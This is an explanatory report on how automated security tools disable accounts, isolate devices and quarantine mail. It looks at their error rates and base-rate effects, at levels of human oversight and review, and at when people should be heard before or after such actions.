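# Human override, escalation and review of automated security actions that affect people's jobs, studies or legal position

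## What is an automated security action, and when does it become a decision about a person?

An automated security action is a step that software takes against an account, device, file or message in response to signs of a threat. The software might disable an employee's account, disconnect a laptop from the network or hold back an email. Organisations rely on these actions because attacks can spread faster than staff can read alerts and can happen in the middle of the night.

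An automated security action formally targets a technical object, such as an account. But a nurse uses an account to see next week's shifts, a student to hand in an essay and a courier to get paid work. A measure against the account therefore also affects its holder, and if there was no attacker, the holder is the only person affected.

### From sensor to response

An automated security action starts with an event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. Nearly all events are harmless, and there are far too many for people to read, so software has to pick out the few that deserve attention.

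Several tools make this selection. Endpoint protection is a program that monitors what runs on each laptop, phone or server (an "endpoint"). Identity protection checks sign-ins for hints that someone other than the account's owner is entering the password. Mail filtering checks messages for malicious links and attachments, and data-loss prevention looks for sensitive files leaving the organisation by email, upload or USB stick.

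Many organisations feed the records from all these tools into one central platform, which applies rules to them and raises alerts. A further layer can then respond without waiting for a person, by running playbooks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes these as predefined sets of actions for specific events, such as isolating the source of the problem. The same guidance warns that a badly tuned playbook can act against ordinary activity and seriously disrupt services. The team that monitors these systems and handles the alerts is called the security operations centre.

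A case published by Microsoft shows how quickly the sequence can run. At QNET, a direct-selling company, a user opened a malicious file. The file started a legitimate Windows utility, which fetched more code from an address the attacker controlled. At 09:23:20 two detection engines raised alerts within the same second, one for suspicious commands and one because the overall pattern matched a real attack. The software spent the next 102 seconds correlating the alerts and choosing a response. It started the isolation playbook at 09:25:16, and twelve seconds later the machine had lost all network contact except with the security service. The process took 128 seconds from the first alert, and no analyst was involved until afterwards. This is a vendor's account of its own product working well, but the order of steps is fairly typical.

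What a tool measures also matters. In Microsoft's identity protection, a user's risk level is the probability that somebody else has got into the account, so a high score marks the user as a likely victim. Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection* describes a feature that ties data-loss prevention to a machine-learned "insider risk level", which is based on each person's own behaviour. In the quick setup, three high-severity sequences of activity that resemble taking data out of the organisation put someone at the top level, where the rules block the sharing of sensitive data, although these rules start in a test mode that only records. Both products use the phrase "risky user", so a manager who sees it on a forwarded screenshot could easily mistake the victim for a suspect.

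### What the person notices

Disabling an account, so that its holder cannot sign in, is the bluntest of the common actions. Where an employer uses one login for everything, the holder loses mail, calendar, files and the payroll portal at once. Microsoft describes its version as an automatic suspension that prevents further damage, such as misuse of the mailbox or an attacker moving from one machine to another.

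Ending someone's sessions is milder. When a person signs in, the service issues a token, a digital pass that saves them from retyping their password. Revoking the token signs them out of whatever they had open and makes them sign in again. Someone with a working password and their phone nearby loses a few minutes and perhaps an unsaved form.

Identity protection often stops short of both and asks for extra proof, such as a code from a phone or a new password. A person who can supply it clears the alert without speaking to anyone. Administrators can also choose a plain block. Microsoft explains that the person then has to contact IT staff or try again from a familiar place or device, but someone who is abroad with a new laptop may have neither. The error message may be the first they have heard of the system. South Dakota State University's *"Your Account is blocked" access restricts at-risk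 users* is a help page for people who see that message while signing in to state systems.

Containing a user is harder for the affected person to recognise. The account stays enabled, but protected devices block its logins, file access and network connections. The person may find that email works but the shared drive doesn't, and report it as a technical fault.

Isolating a device cuts off most of its traffic but keeps its connection to the security service. According to Microsoft's *Explain device actions*, the user sees a notification, and staff who isolate a machine by hand can leave Outlook and Teams working. Containing a device makes the organisation's other machines refuse its traffic. The effect on the user is much the same in both cases, since the laptop turns on but can reach almost nothing.

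Quarantining a message or file means holding it where it can do no harm. The recipient may not notice that it is missing, and the sender may believe it arrived. If it was a signed contract or an appeal form, a missed deadline may be the first sign that something went wrong.

### Containment and sanction

All of these actions are forms of containment, meaning temporary steps meant to stop a suspected attack, with no finding about who is to blame. A sanction is a penalty, such as dismissal or a failed module, that an organisation imposes on a person after a finding against them. The two have different justifications, but the person affected may not feel the difference, since an employee locked out by software and one suspended by a manager are both at home without email.

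Containment on suspicion is defensible because the action is supposed to be brief and reversible, and because waiting for proof may give the attacker time to finish. These reasons do not apply to a sanction, which is meant to last and can wait for a disciplinary panel to read the file without letting an attack spread. The panel can therefore be expected to establish what happened and who did it, and to hear the person before deciding.

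Better detection doesn't establish whether a person was at fault. The QNET alert was correct, since an attack was running on that machine, but the user who opened the file may have done nothing worse than fall for a trick. The industry's usual measures have the same limit. A false positive is an alert or action against something harmless, and precision is the share of alerts or actions that were right, meaning that a threat was really there. Even a detector with perfect precision could therefore give an employer no information about fault.

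In practice, the duration of a measure and the definition of an "incident" both blur the line between a security action and a decision about a person. Nelson and colleagues advise considering how long a containment measure will last, from an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours to a permanent fix. An account that is still disabled after three weeks, with nobody investigating, has become a suspension, even if staff recorded it as something else. Under the US legal definition that the NIST guidance adopts, an "incident" can be an attack on a system or a violation of "acceptable use policies", the rules for staff and students. The same analysts can therefore find a foreign ransomware attack and an employee's installation of a forbidden program in the same queue, under the same heading. Insider-risk tools make the distinction even harder to maintain, because the suspicion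 is about the account holder from the start.

### Three routes from containment to personal consequences

Containment can cause someone to lose a job, a degree or a legal right in three ways. The loss of access may do the harm by itself, someone may later use the alert as evidence, or the security team may refer the case to people with the power to punish. The examples that follow are invented.

Loss of access can amount to a decision about a person. For example, a courier who gets work through an app breaks their phone on Friday evening and signs in from a borrowed one. The platform's identity protection blocks the account, and the support desk is closed until Monday. An agent then lifts the block in two minutes with an apology, but the courier has already lost the weekend's pay. Nobody accused the courier of anything or decided that they should earn nothing for two days, but the block had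 the same effect on them as such a decision.

Reuse of an alert as evidence takes longer. A sales manager copies four hundred files to a USB stick to work on a train. The data-loss prevention system raises a high-severity alert for "exfiltration", and an analyst phones her, accepts her explanation and closes the case without recording the call. Five months later she leaves for a competitor, and her former employer's lawyer finds the alert but no record of her explanation. The alert's label was meant to help analysts decide what to look at first, but it now reads like an accusation.

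The NIST guidance shows why this can happen so easily. Nelson and colleagues note that most malware cases never lead to a prosecution, so responders might not follow formal chain-of-custody procedures in every incident, meaning the documented handling that lets a court trust an exhibit. They add that the data still counts as evidence. Material that a team gathered quickly to stop an attack therefore remains available for purposes that call for more care.

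Referrals start with the security team. For example, a student's account sends hundreds of fraudulent messages overnight, and the software disables it. The logs show that the messages came from the student's own laptop, so the analyst passes the file to the academic misconduct board, and the university informs the police because some recipients lost money. A week later, a technician finds that an intruder had been controlling the laptop remotely. The university was right to disable the account, and would have been negligent not to. Its mistake came at the referral, when it treated evidence about the laptop as proof of what the student had done.

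The routes can combine, and one can hide another. If an employee is locked out and misses a disciplinary hearing because the invitation went to their disabled mailbox, they have been harmed through two routes.

An automated action becomes a decision about a person either immediately, when losing the account harms the holder in a way that a later apology won't repair, or afterwards, when someone treats a technical output as a conclusion about conduct. The software may behave the same way in both cases as it does in the thousands of cases where the only consequence is a new password.

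### The vocabulary of human control

In a human review, a person examines the case before or after the action takes effect. An override is a human decision that stops or reverses the software's action. In Microsoft's security product for small businesses, the override is a button marked "Undo", which works only for staff with the security administrator role; neither the locked-out employee nor their manager can use it. Software can also reverse an automated action, but this is not an override because no person made the decision. For example, Microsoft warns customers that scripts which routinely check that all current employees have working accounts could switch an account back on in the middle of an attack.

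Escalation means passing a case, under set conditions, to someone with more authority or a different responsibility. For example, an analyst might pass a case to the head of security, or the security team might pass one to HR. Nelson and colleagues, writing for NIST, use narrower terms, with "escalation" for adding resources or time and "elevation" for bringing in higher management. The sales manager's case went wrong because it had no audit trail, which is a record from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what acted, what they did and why.

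When a person is involved matters at least as much as whether one is involved at all. A person may approve the action beforehand, supervise the software and be able to stop it, or only learn of the action afterwards. UnderDefense's *Human in the Loop SOC Design* (2026) sets out the industry's terms for these arrangements, which are human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. *A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) uses a finer scale of five levels. Job titles and settings are a poor guide to which arrangement is in force. QNET's analysts in effect learned of the isolation afterwards, because it came only 128 seconds after the alert. Their power to release the machine at any time made them look like supervisors.

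That weakens the kind of control regulators emphasize most. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It treats oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect. Fast containment leaves almost no time for that, so the burden of oversight shifts to whoever looks at the case next.

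The person who makes the decision has to do more than agree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Data protection law has a related category, the solely automated decision, which is one made without meaningful human involvement. An HR officer who signs a dismissal letter because of an alert they cannot interpret is at least close to making such a decision.

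The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends that more than one person independently oversee any decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, and it gives disciplinary proceedings as an example. A security team could not arrange this in the two minutes it takes to isolate a laptop, but a disciplinary panel has weeks to do so.

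## How do these systems decide to act, and how often are they wrong?

Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft Defender, isolated the QNET laptop. It is a useful example because Microsoft has published an outline of how the feature decides to act and a figure for how often it is right.

### From scattered signals to a locked account

Simple blocking reacts to one sign, such as a file already known to be malicious. Attack disruption waits until several signs fit together, and Microsoft describes it in three stages. Defender first gathers signals from devices, sign-ins, email and cloud applications, and groups those that seem to belong to the same attack into a single incident. For example, an unfamiliar sign-in means little by itself, but it looks like payment fraud if the same account then starts hiding incoming mail and sending altered invoices. Defender next identifies the accounts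 and devices that the attacker controls and is using to spread, and then acts against them.

These systems use several kinds of model. Graph models represent accounts, devices and files as points joined by lines, which makes them well suited to tracing an attack from one machine to the next. Boosted decision trees add up many small rules, each built to correct the errors of the ones before. Microsoft also lists neural networks and small language models. It trains them all on data from its security products, its intelligence about attackers and lessons from customers' past incidents.

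Before releasing a new detector widely, Microsoft runs it in audit mode, which records the detector's hits without acting on them. Microsoft then gradually releases the detectors that pass, and staff keep monitoring the results. But because audit mode locks nobody out, nobody complains to the help desk, and reviewers have to find mistakes without help from the people who could most easily point them out.

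The harm from a mistake depends on which action the software takes. "Disable user" changes the organisation's directory, the central list of accounts that other systems check at sign-in. Many organisations keep a directory on their own servers and a synchronised copy in Microsoft's cloud, in which case the software disables the account in both. A teacher whose account is wrongly disabled loses every service that uses the directory. "Contain user" does not change the directory. It works only through devices that run Defender, so a wrongly contained teacher can probably still read email on a phone.

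Microsoft reports that in the QNET case, the software found malicious code already running on one machine, with no sign that the attack was spreading. It isolated the device; locking the account alone would have left the code running.

### What "99%" means

Microsoft says it keeps the confidence level for containment actions at 99% or higher. It defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, so it is claiming that at least 99 of every 100 detections are real attacks, not that the software is 99% sure about each account.

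If exactly 99% of actions were correct, about 100 of every 10,000 would be wrong. A company that sees twenty actions a year could expect one mistake every five years, so its staff might reasonably come to think the system is infallible, even though mistakes would occur steadily across all of the vendor's customers.

The figure is Microsoft's own. The company says it uses real production data and separates true from false positives by combining machine-learning outputs, correlation across its products and expert classification. Some of the evidence that led to an action may therefore also be used to judge whether it was correct, so the assessment could repeat the detector's errors. Microsoft's description also does not give the number of actions, and it uses a single percentage for measures as different as containing a login and disabling an account.

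Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks the software missed. A vendor can raise precision by acting only in the clearest cases and leaving the rest to analysts. That may well be the right policy for automatic lockouts, but it means the 99% can't be compared with a detection rate.

### What independent testers measure

Independent laboratories publish false-alarm figures. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) covered sixteen business products. In the part that used malicious web addresses and similar threats, Microsoft, Cisco and VIPRE raised no false alarms on clean software and websites, CrowdStrike raised two, and ManageEngine raised sixteen. The factsheet doesn't give the number of clean items in the test, so readers can't calculate false-alarm rates from these counts. None of the products raised an alarm on common business software.

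Results were worse for non-business software and uncommon files. Microsoft stayed in the lowest band, with at most five false alarms, but CrowdStrike had 16 to 30, and Elastic, ManageEngine and Trellix each had 31 to 65. AV-Comparatives advises organisations that write their own software to take these results into account. A research student who compiles her own programs is probably more exposed to false alarms than a colleague who uses only Word.

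SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026), which covers April to June, gave all six products full marks for handling legitimate software. Microsoft's product had the lowest protection score, 96%, so its errors in that test were missed attacks.

The nonprofit research organisation MITRE instead tests security products by imitating whole attacks step by step. Its 2024 round showed that a detection rate alone is not enough to judge a product. William Booth, who runs the evaluations, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations* that certain vendors had detected 100% of the attack steps with a false-positive rate of 90%. Microsoft reported no false positives for its own product in that round. MITRE does not list Microsoft among the eleven participants for 2025. CrowdStrike took part that year and announced complete detection, complete protection and zero false positives.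 MITRE doesn't rank the vendors, and TechSpective's *MITRE Doesn't Pick Winners* (2025) points out that almost all of them find a way to present the results as a win.

These tests are good evidence that the better products seldom block ordinary software. But they measure reactions to files, websites and staged attacks, and none measures how often a product disables the account of someone who was working normally. They therefore provide no independent figure to compare with the vendor's 99%.

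### Why rare offenders are so hard to find

A detector can also be called "99% accurate" when most of the people it flags are innocent. Suppose that five people in a workforce of 10,000 are stealing data, and a detector catches 99% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will probably flag all five thieves, along with about 100 of the 9,995 innocent employees. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are guilty, is therefore under 5%.

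The general formula is:

precision = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *p* is the base rate (the share of the group who are offenders), *d* is the share of offenders the detector catches, and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags. The result depends heavily on *p*. With 500 offenders among the 10,000, the same detector would have a precision of about 84%. It would reach 99% only if half the workforce were stealing. To reach 99% with five offenders, it could flag no more than about one innocent person in 200,000.

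This helps explain how attack disruption could plausibly achieve its figure. The software combines several signals into one incident before it assesses whether to disable an account, so real attacks should be far more common among the cases it assesses than among sign-ins in general. An insider-risk tool that scores every employee every day does not narrow its cases first.

People tend to notice the reassuring 1% error rate and forget the base rate. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described the consequences of this "base-rate fallacy" for intrusion detection. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argued that the field still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. Developers make this mistake too. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that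 produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They only later traced the surplus to the base rate.

That team nevertheless preferred extra false positives to missed attacks, because analysts can sift through the alerts. That makes sense for a system that only raises alerts, but if the software locks accounts by itself, every extra false positive stops someone from working.

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google has used since 2018 to find insider threats. It compares the people an employee works with, identified from meetings, code reviews and reporting lines, with the people who have recently opened a given document or database. A model converts each group into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the two lists. If the distance is large, the detector treats the access as unusual for that employee.

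Kantchelian and colleagues regard the 1% false-positive rates common in earlier research as unusable at Google's scale. Even a 0.1% rate would produce 10,000 false alerts a day in a company that logs ten million events daily. They report a rate below 0.01% for their own system. To test it, fifteen employees spent two weeks trying to reach sensitive material outside their normal work. The researchers calculated that analysts would find three or four of the fifteen by auditing the ten highest-ranked people each day.

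That is an impressive result for a company of more than 100,000 employees. But ten audits a day over two weeks means up to 140 audits, so most of the people near the top of the list had presumably done nothing wrong. A high score in this design leads only to an audit, and it would be a very poor reason to lock someone out.

Language models can also raise many false alarms. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two models on 381 normal log entries and four that showed insider activity. Both models caught all four, but one also flagged slightly more than 10% of the normal entries. That is about forty false alarms for four real ones, in a sample where insider activity was far more common than an employer would expect.

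### One upstream error, many lockouts

A single fault can cause a great many mistakes at once, as happened with Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, over the Easter weekend of 2025. The arithmetic so far does not account for such clusters because it is based on mistakes occurring at random.

*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) is an administrator's first-hand report of being unable to sign in to Teams on Saturday 19 April. Entra listed the administrator's account as risky because of "leaked credentials". According to the audit log, an application called MACE Credential Revocation had cancelled the account's existing sign-in tokens at 05:01 UTC. The application had appeared in the organisation's system at 05:00:42. Microsoft's service health page showed no fault.

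Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) describes a Reddit thread in which other administrators told similar stories of receiving batches of alerts about passwords supposedly found on the dark web. Some of the affected people signed in without a password, so a leaked password was an unlikely explanation. Suspicion fell on the new application, which is meant to pass on warnings about leaked credentials. The following Monday, SANS, a security training organisation, also blamed a newly enabled Microsoft feature.

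Microsoft gave a different explanation, which both Petri and Office 365 for IT Pros reproduce. It said that on Friday 18 April it discovered it was storing some users' tokens in its internal logs, when it should have logged only information about the tokens. It invalidated those tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have been compromised. Microsoft said it had no indication that anyone had misused the tokens.

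The two accounts are compatible. The audit log links the new application to the cancelled tokens, and Microsoft may have used that application for the clean-up, although it didn't mention the application in its statement. Microsoft dated the alerts to Sunday 20 April, a day later than the date in the log. It spoke of "a small percentage of users" and gave no number.

Many organisations were affected at once because they all relied on risk levels that Microsoft calculates centrally. Each customer sets a rule for responding to those levels, such as blocking anyone at high risk. These rules can work as intended and still lock out innocent people if the risk level is wrong. A local administrator sees only the words "leaked credentials" and has no leaked password to examine. Testing a detector in audit mode wouldn't necessarily help, since the false alerts in this incident came from a maintenance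 job.

Even when precision averages 99%, errors can come in clusters separated by long quiet periods. A help desk that can easily handle one wrongful lockout a month may then have to handle a year's worth in one morning.

### When the post stops arriving

Mail filters have the same weakness. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), the closing notice for an incident in its Exchange Online mail service, attributes the problem to an updated rule about web addresses that was meant to catch more sophisticated phishing but also quarantined legitimate messages. The incident lasted about seven and a half days, from 00:26 UTC on 5 February 2026 to 14:00 UTC on 12 February, which is long enough for a seven-day appeal period to start and end.

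IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) collects Microsoft's updates, which show why the repair took so long. On the first day engineers put the affected addresses on an allow list, and they soon expected new mail to get through. On 7 February customers reported fresh quarantines. Two days later a fault in the unblocking process delayed the release of messages, which then went out in stages. Microsoft didn't state in its closing notice how many messages the rule had caught.

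In September 2025 an anti-spam service misjudged web addresses that appeared inside other web addresses. Microsoft's *MO1148487* (2025) reported more than 6,000 wrongly flagged addresses while engineers were still working on the fault. Users couldn't open the links, and some messages were quarantined. Administrators could also receive alerts titled "A potentially malicious URL click was detected involving one user", so an employee could trigger a security alert by clicking a safe link in an ordinary email.

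There have been other errors like these. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that a machine-learning model marked messages from Gmail as spam in May 2025. On 2 September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*, Defender blocked links to Google searches in email and Teams for about seven and a half hours. Microsoft's faults attract attention because its services are so widely used, and these examples can't show whether other vendors do better.

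### Ordinary behaviour that looks suspicious

Many detectors look for departures from routine, which many honest people also make. Someone who signs in from London and then, after a flight, from Singapore may look like two people sharing a password. A VPN, which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, can create the same impression without any travel. A shared account for a hospital ward or reception desk does have several users, and their combined activity doesn't match any one person's habits.

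Some assistive software has to do much the same things as spyware and remote-control malware. A screen reader reads the contents of other programs' windows, and voice-control software sends keystrokes and clicks for the user. A well-designed security product will recognise the common assistive programs, but a rare or home-made one may be harder to tell from an attack.

Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, built a simulated company that shows some of these problems. Its signs of an insider threat include late-night logins, unfamiliar devices and connections from a home address or VPN. Ten language models had to find the culprits among the staff. In a period before anyone had done anything wrong, most models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, or about 2%. The worst, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 39 of them, or 81%.

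The most instructive case in the simulation is Chris, an employee who was the victim of a phone scam. Seventeen minutes after the scammer's call, someone signed in to Chris's account from an unknown device at a residential address. All ten models connected the call with the login, but eight still classified Chris as suspicious or a likely threat. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, noticed that Chris was also working normally that day from his usual device, which suggested that someone else was using his account. Flynt tested one simulated company with three culprits, and stronger models have appeared since, so the percentages are weak evidence about products in use today. The same mistake could plausibly happen in a real office, where an analyst would see Chris's name beside every suspicious event.

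An overall error rate doesn't show whether such errors fall more heavily on some groups than others. For example, if 500 of 10,000 innocent employees work nights or travel constantly, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of those 500 and 0.5% of the rest, it flags about 98 people. Its overall false-positive rate is only about 1%, but about half of the people it flags belong to the 5% who work nights or travel constantly.

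The AV-Comparatives and SE Labs tests can't show a gap of this kind, because their false-alarm figures concern software and websites. Microsoft's 99% is a single figure for everyone. Research on other software that monitors behaviour offers a method. *Illuminating the Unseen* (2024) examined eight algorithms that try to detect depression, and compared how often each wrongly flagged people in protected and unprotected groups. An employer could do the same with its own lockouts by checking whether night staff, frequent travellers or users of assistive software make up a larger share of the cases that turned out to be harmless than of the workforce.

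## Which actions may software take before a person has looked?

Any organisation that lets software disable accounts will sometimes disable the wrong one. It can let the software act and correct mistakes afterwards, or require an analyst to look first. But waiting also does harm when an alert is right, because the attacker carries on in the meantime.

### How fast attackers move

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracks "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first system they enter to another. The average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one case, data theft began within four minutes.

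An analyst who is already watching the right screen could check an alert in 29 minutes, but nobody could check one in 27 seconds. Even QNET's software would have been too late, because it took 128 seconds to isolate the laptop.

Attacks on accounts can be just as quick. CrowdStrike's threat hunting report (2026) describes a criminal group that deceives employees over the phone and once began stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account. An analyst who approved a lockout ten minutes after the takeover would have been too late.

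Some criminals only break in, then pass the access to a second group that may deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the 22-second figure measures how soon the second group could start work, not how soon it does damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that the pattern appeared in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

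Kutscher also reports that the median "dwell time", the period an intruder spends inside a system before anyone notices, rose from 11 days to 14. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. If someone has been inside for four months, a ten-minute phone call before the lockout will seldom do much harm, although an intruder who notices the investigation may speed up. In the North Korean cases the suspect is the employee, and innocent people have the most to lose from that kind of suspicion. Mandiant's figures give little reason to act on it within seconds.

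CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell protection against fast attackers, and their figures describe real intrusions. These figures support acting quickly when an alert is right, but they don't measure how likely an alert is to be right.

### The cost of a wrong lockout

The harm from a wrong lockout depends on when it happens. Losing access for an hour might mildly irritate an office worker on a quiet afternoon, but it could make a student miss most of an online exam. A typical alert contains no information about exams or shifts, so the software treats both people alike. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) also warns executives about automated actions that impede staff responding to an incident.

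The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers automated response usually unsuitable for organisations that have no established monitoring platform or no experienced security team. This is a problem for small organisations, such as a school without night staff, which has a lot to gain from software that can stop an attack at 3 a.m. but has nobody on duty to notice if the software locks out the wrong person.

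### Two scales of autonomy

Researchers have arranged the options between "always act" and "always ask" into scales. *A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* draws on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adapts a general model of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The two scales are similar, and both run from 0 to 4.

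| Level | *A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* | Ghanem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything by hand | A person acts; software may supply information |
| 1 | Software ranks alerts and recommends steps; analysts decide | Software proposes; a person decides and acts |
| 2 | Software prepares the response and waits for approval of critical steps | Software acts once a person has approved that particular action |
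| 3 | Software acts alone in defined cases; analysts supervise and handle exceptions | Software acts within limits that a person set in advance; people can veto, and they audit a sample |
| 4 | Software runs the whole response, including recovery; analysts audit it | Software acts; people learn of it afterwards or not at all |

They differ in how an organisation picks the level. The *Unified Framework* has a formula:

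A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

*A* is the degree of autonomy, *C* the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the trust the software has earned, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust depends on the software's past performance, its uncertainty and how well it explains its output. The two λs are weights. If both are 0.5, a fairly simple task (*C* = 0.4) with high risk (*R* = 0.8) and a trust of 0.5 has an autonomy of 0.7, which is Level 3. If trust rises to 0.9, autonomy rises to 0.94, which is Level 4.

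When trust is 1, autonomy is also 1, whatever the risk. Software with an excellent record could then lock people out unsupervised, however much a mistake would hurt them. The formula also has no separate term for whether anyone can undo the action. The framework's examples are more cautious. At Level 2, the software waits for an analyst before it isolates critical servers or "privileged" accounts, which have wide powers over the system. But a student's account has no such powers, so this exception wouldn't protect the student from being locked out on the morning of an exam.

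Ghanem starts from the properties of the action. The highest permissible level depends on how bad a mistake would be, how quickly someone could undo it, and whether the decision can wait as long as a competent review takes. It also depends on whether an independent check on the software exists and whether an adversary can manipulate the software's inputs. Reversibility counts most. At Level 3 the software acts inside an "action envelope", a set of reversible steps with limited consequences that an accountable person has authorised in advance. Blocking a source for a limited time qualifies. Isolating a working server qualifies only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Otherwise a person has to approve. (Ghanem's detailed criteria are a little looser, since a good independent check can stand in for reversibility.)

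Ghanem's examples don't include disabling a person's account, which is hard to place in the scheme. An administrator can restore the account in seconds, but that doesn't undo an exam the person missed while locked out. Ghanem requires that the organisation can tolerate the time a reversal takes, but the person locked out may be able to tolerate far less. If the organisation takes that person's deadline seriously, disabling the account could belong at Level 3 on most days and at Level 2 during an exam.

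Level 2 is unusual in requiring the approver to judge the evidence before seeing the software's recommendation, because people who see the answer first tend to adopt it. A security team can't fully meet this condition, since a case reaches an analyst only because the software flagged it. A tool could still show the sign-in records first and hide the risk score and proposed lockout until the analyst has given a judgement. Ghanem presents the benefit of judging first as a hypothesis to be tested, and how well approvers check in practice is a separate question.

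Ghanem also doesn't want a person to approve every action. When there are too many alerts, people start approving actions without properly checking them. Ghanem predicts that auditing a sample of automatic actions would then catch more mistakes than having a person approve each one.

### A rule for acting or asking

Neither scale tells an analyst what to do about one particular alert. A comparison of expected harms can at least make the choice explicit. The software should act at once if:

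p × D > (1 − p) × E

Here *p* is the chance that the alert is right, *D* is only the harm the attacker would do during the wait for a person, and *E* is the harm a wrong action does until someone reviews it. *D* and *E* need a common unit, but no accepted one exists, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose an alert about a student's account has a 90% chance of being right, and *D*, the harm of waiting if it is right, is 20. The expected harm of waiting is 0.9 × 20 = 18. On an ordinary day, *E*, the harm of a wrong lockout, might be 100. The expected harm of acting is then 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the software should act. During an exam, *E* might be 300, which raises the expected harm of acting to 30, so the software should ask a person first.

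Under the same rule, the software should act if *p* is greater than E ÷ (D + E). This threshold is about 83% on the ordinary day and 94% during the exam. A detector that was right 99% of the time would exceed both thresholds, so the software should lock the student out even in the middle of the exam. But a vendor's average precision may not hold for this kind of alert.

Small errors in the inputs can change the answer. On the ordinary day, lowering *p* from 0.85 to 0.8 switches the answer from acting (17 against 15) to asking (16 against 20). Few security teams could tell an 85% alert from an 80% one, and *D* and *E* are even harder to estimate.

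The organisation can also change the inputs. If the university put an analyst on call during exams who could release an account within five minutes, *E* might fall from 300 to 60. *D* would also fall, perhaps to 15, because an attacker would have less time if the software waited. The comparison would then be 13.5 for waiting against 6 for acting, so the software could act first even during the exam. A faster review helps most when the attacker does damage in the first few minutes and the account holder could manage without access for that long.

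A more serious problem is that the rule counts no harm from a correct lockout, although the holder of a hijacked account is usually a victim too. A student whose account really has an intruder in it still misses the exam. If the lockout does the holder harm *E* whether or not the alert is right, the comparison is 18 against 100 even on the ordinary day, and the software should ask. *D* would have to be above about 111 to justify acting. It could easily be that high if the intruder was about to encrypt the university's servers, but perhaps not if the account was only sending spam.

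Most of the harm *D* falls on the organisation, its customers and other users, while the harm *E* falls largely on one person. The organisation estimates both and has an obvious reason to underestimate *E*. Even if its estimates are honest, adding up the harms can make many small inconveniences outweigh the loss of one student's degree.

An average *p* can also lead to the wrong decision for people whose habits set off more false alarms. Suppose six in seven alerts concern people with regular office hours, and 95% of those alerts are right. The rest concern people who travel or work nights, and 60% of those are right. The average is still 90%, so under the rule the software would act on an ordinary day. For the travellers and night workers alone, the comparison is 12 against 40, so the software should ask a person first.

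### When the hearing may come afterwards

Someone facing a serious loss may also have a claim to be heard that doesn't depend on the totals. American courts have long had to decide when a public body may act before holding a hearing, and the leading case is the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It concerns the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds government bodies, such as state universities, but not private employers.

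George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when a state agency concluded in 1972 that he had recovered. The payments stopped without a hearing. Eldridge argued that he should have had one first, and the lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. It weighed three factors:

1. the private interest that the action affects;
2. the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
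3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge would get full back pay if he won, so he risked only an interruption in his income. The Court accepted that this could be a real hardship, since a final decision took more than a year. But disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). In that case the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off payments, because people might otherwise have nothing to live on while they waited. A courier who lives from week to week is closer to the welfare claimants than to Eldridge.

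On the risk of error, the Court noted that most disability decisions rest on written medical reports, which a hearing would do little to improve. The parties disputed how often the agency was wrong, citing reversal rates of 58.6% for one group of appealed decisions and 3.3% by the government's overall measure. The Court considered the figures relevant but not decisive.

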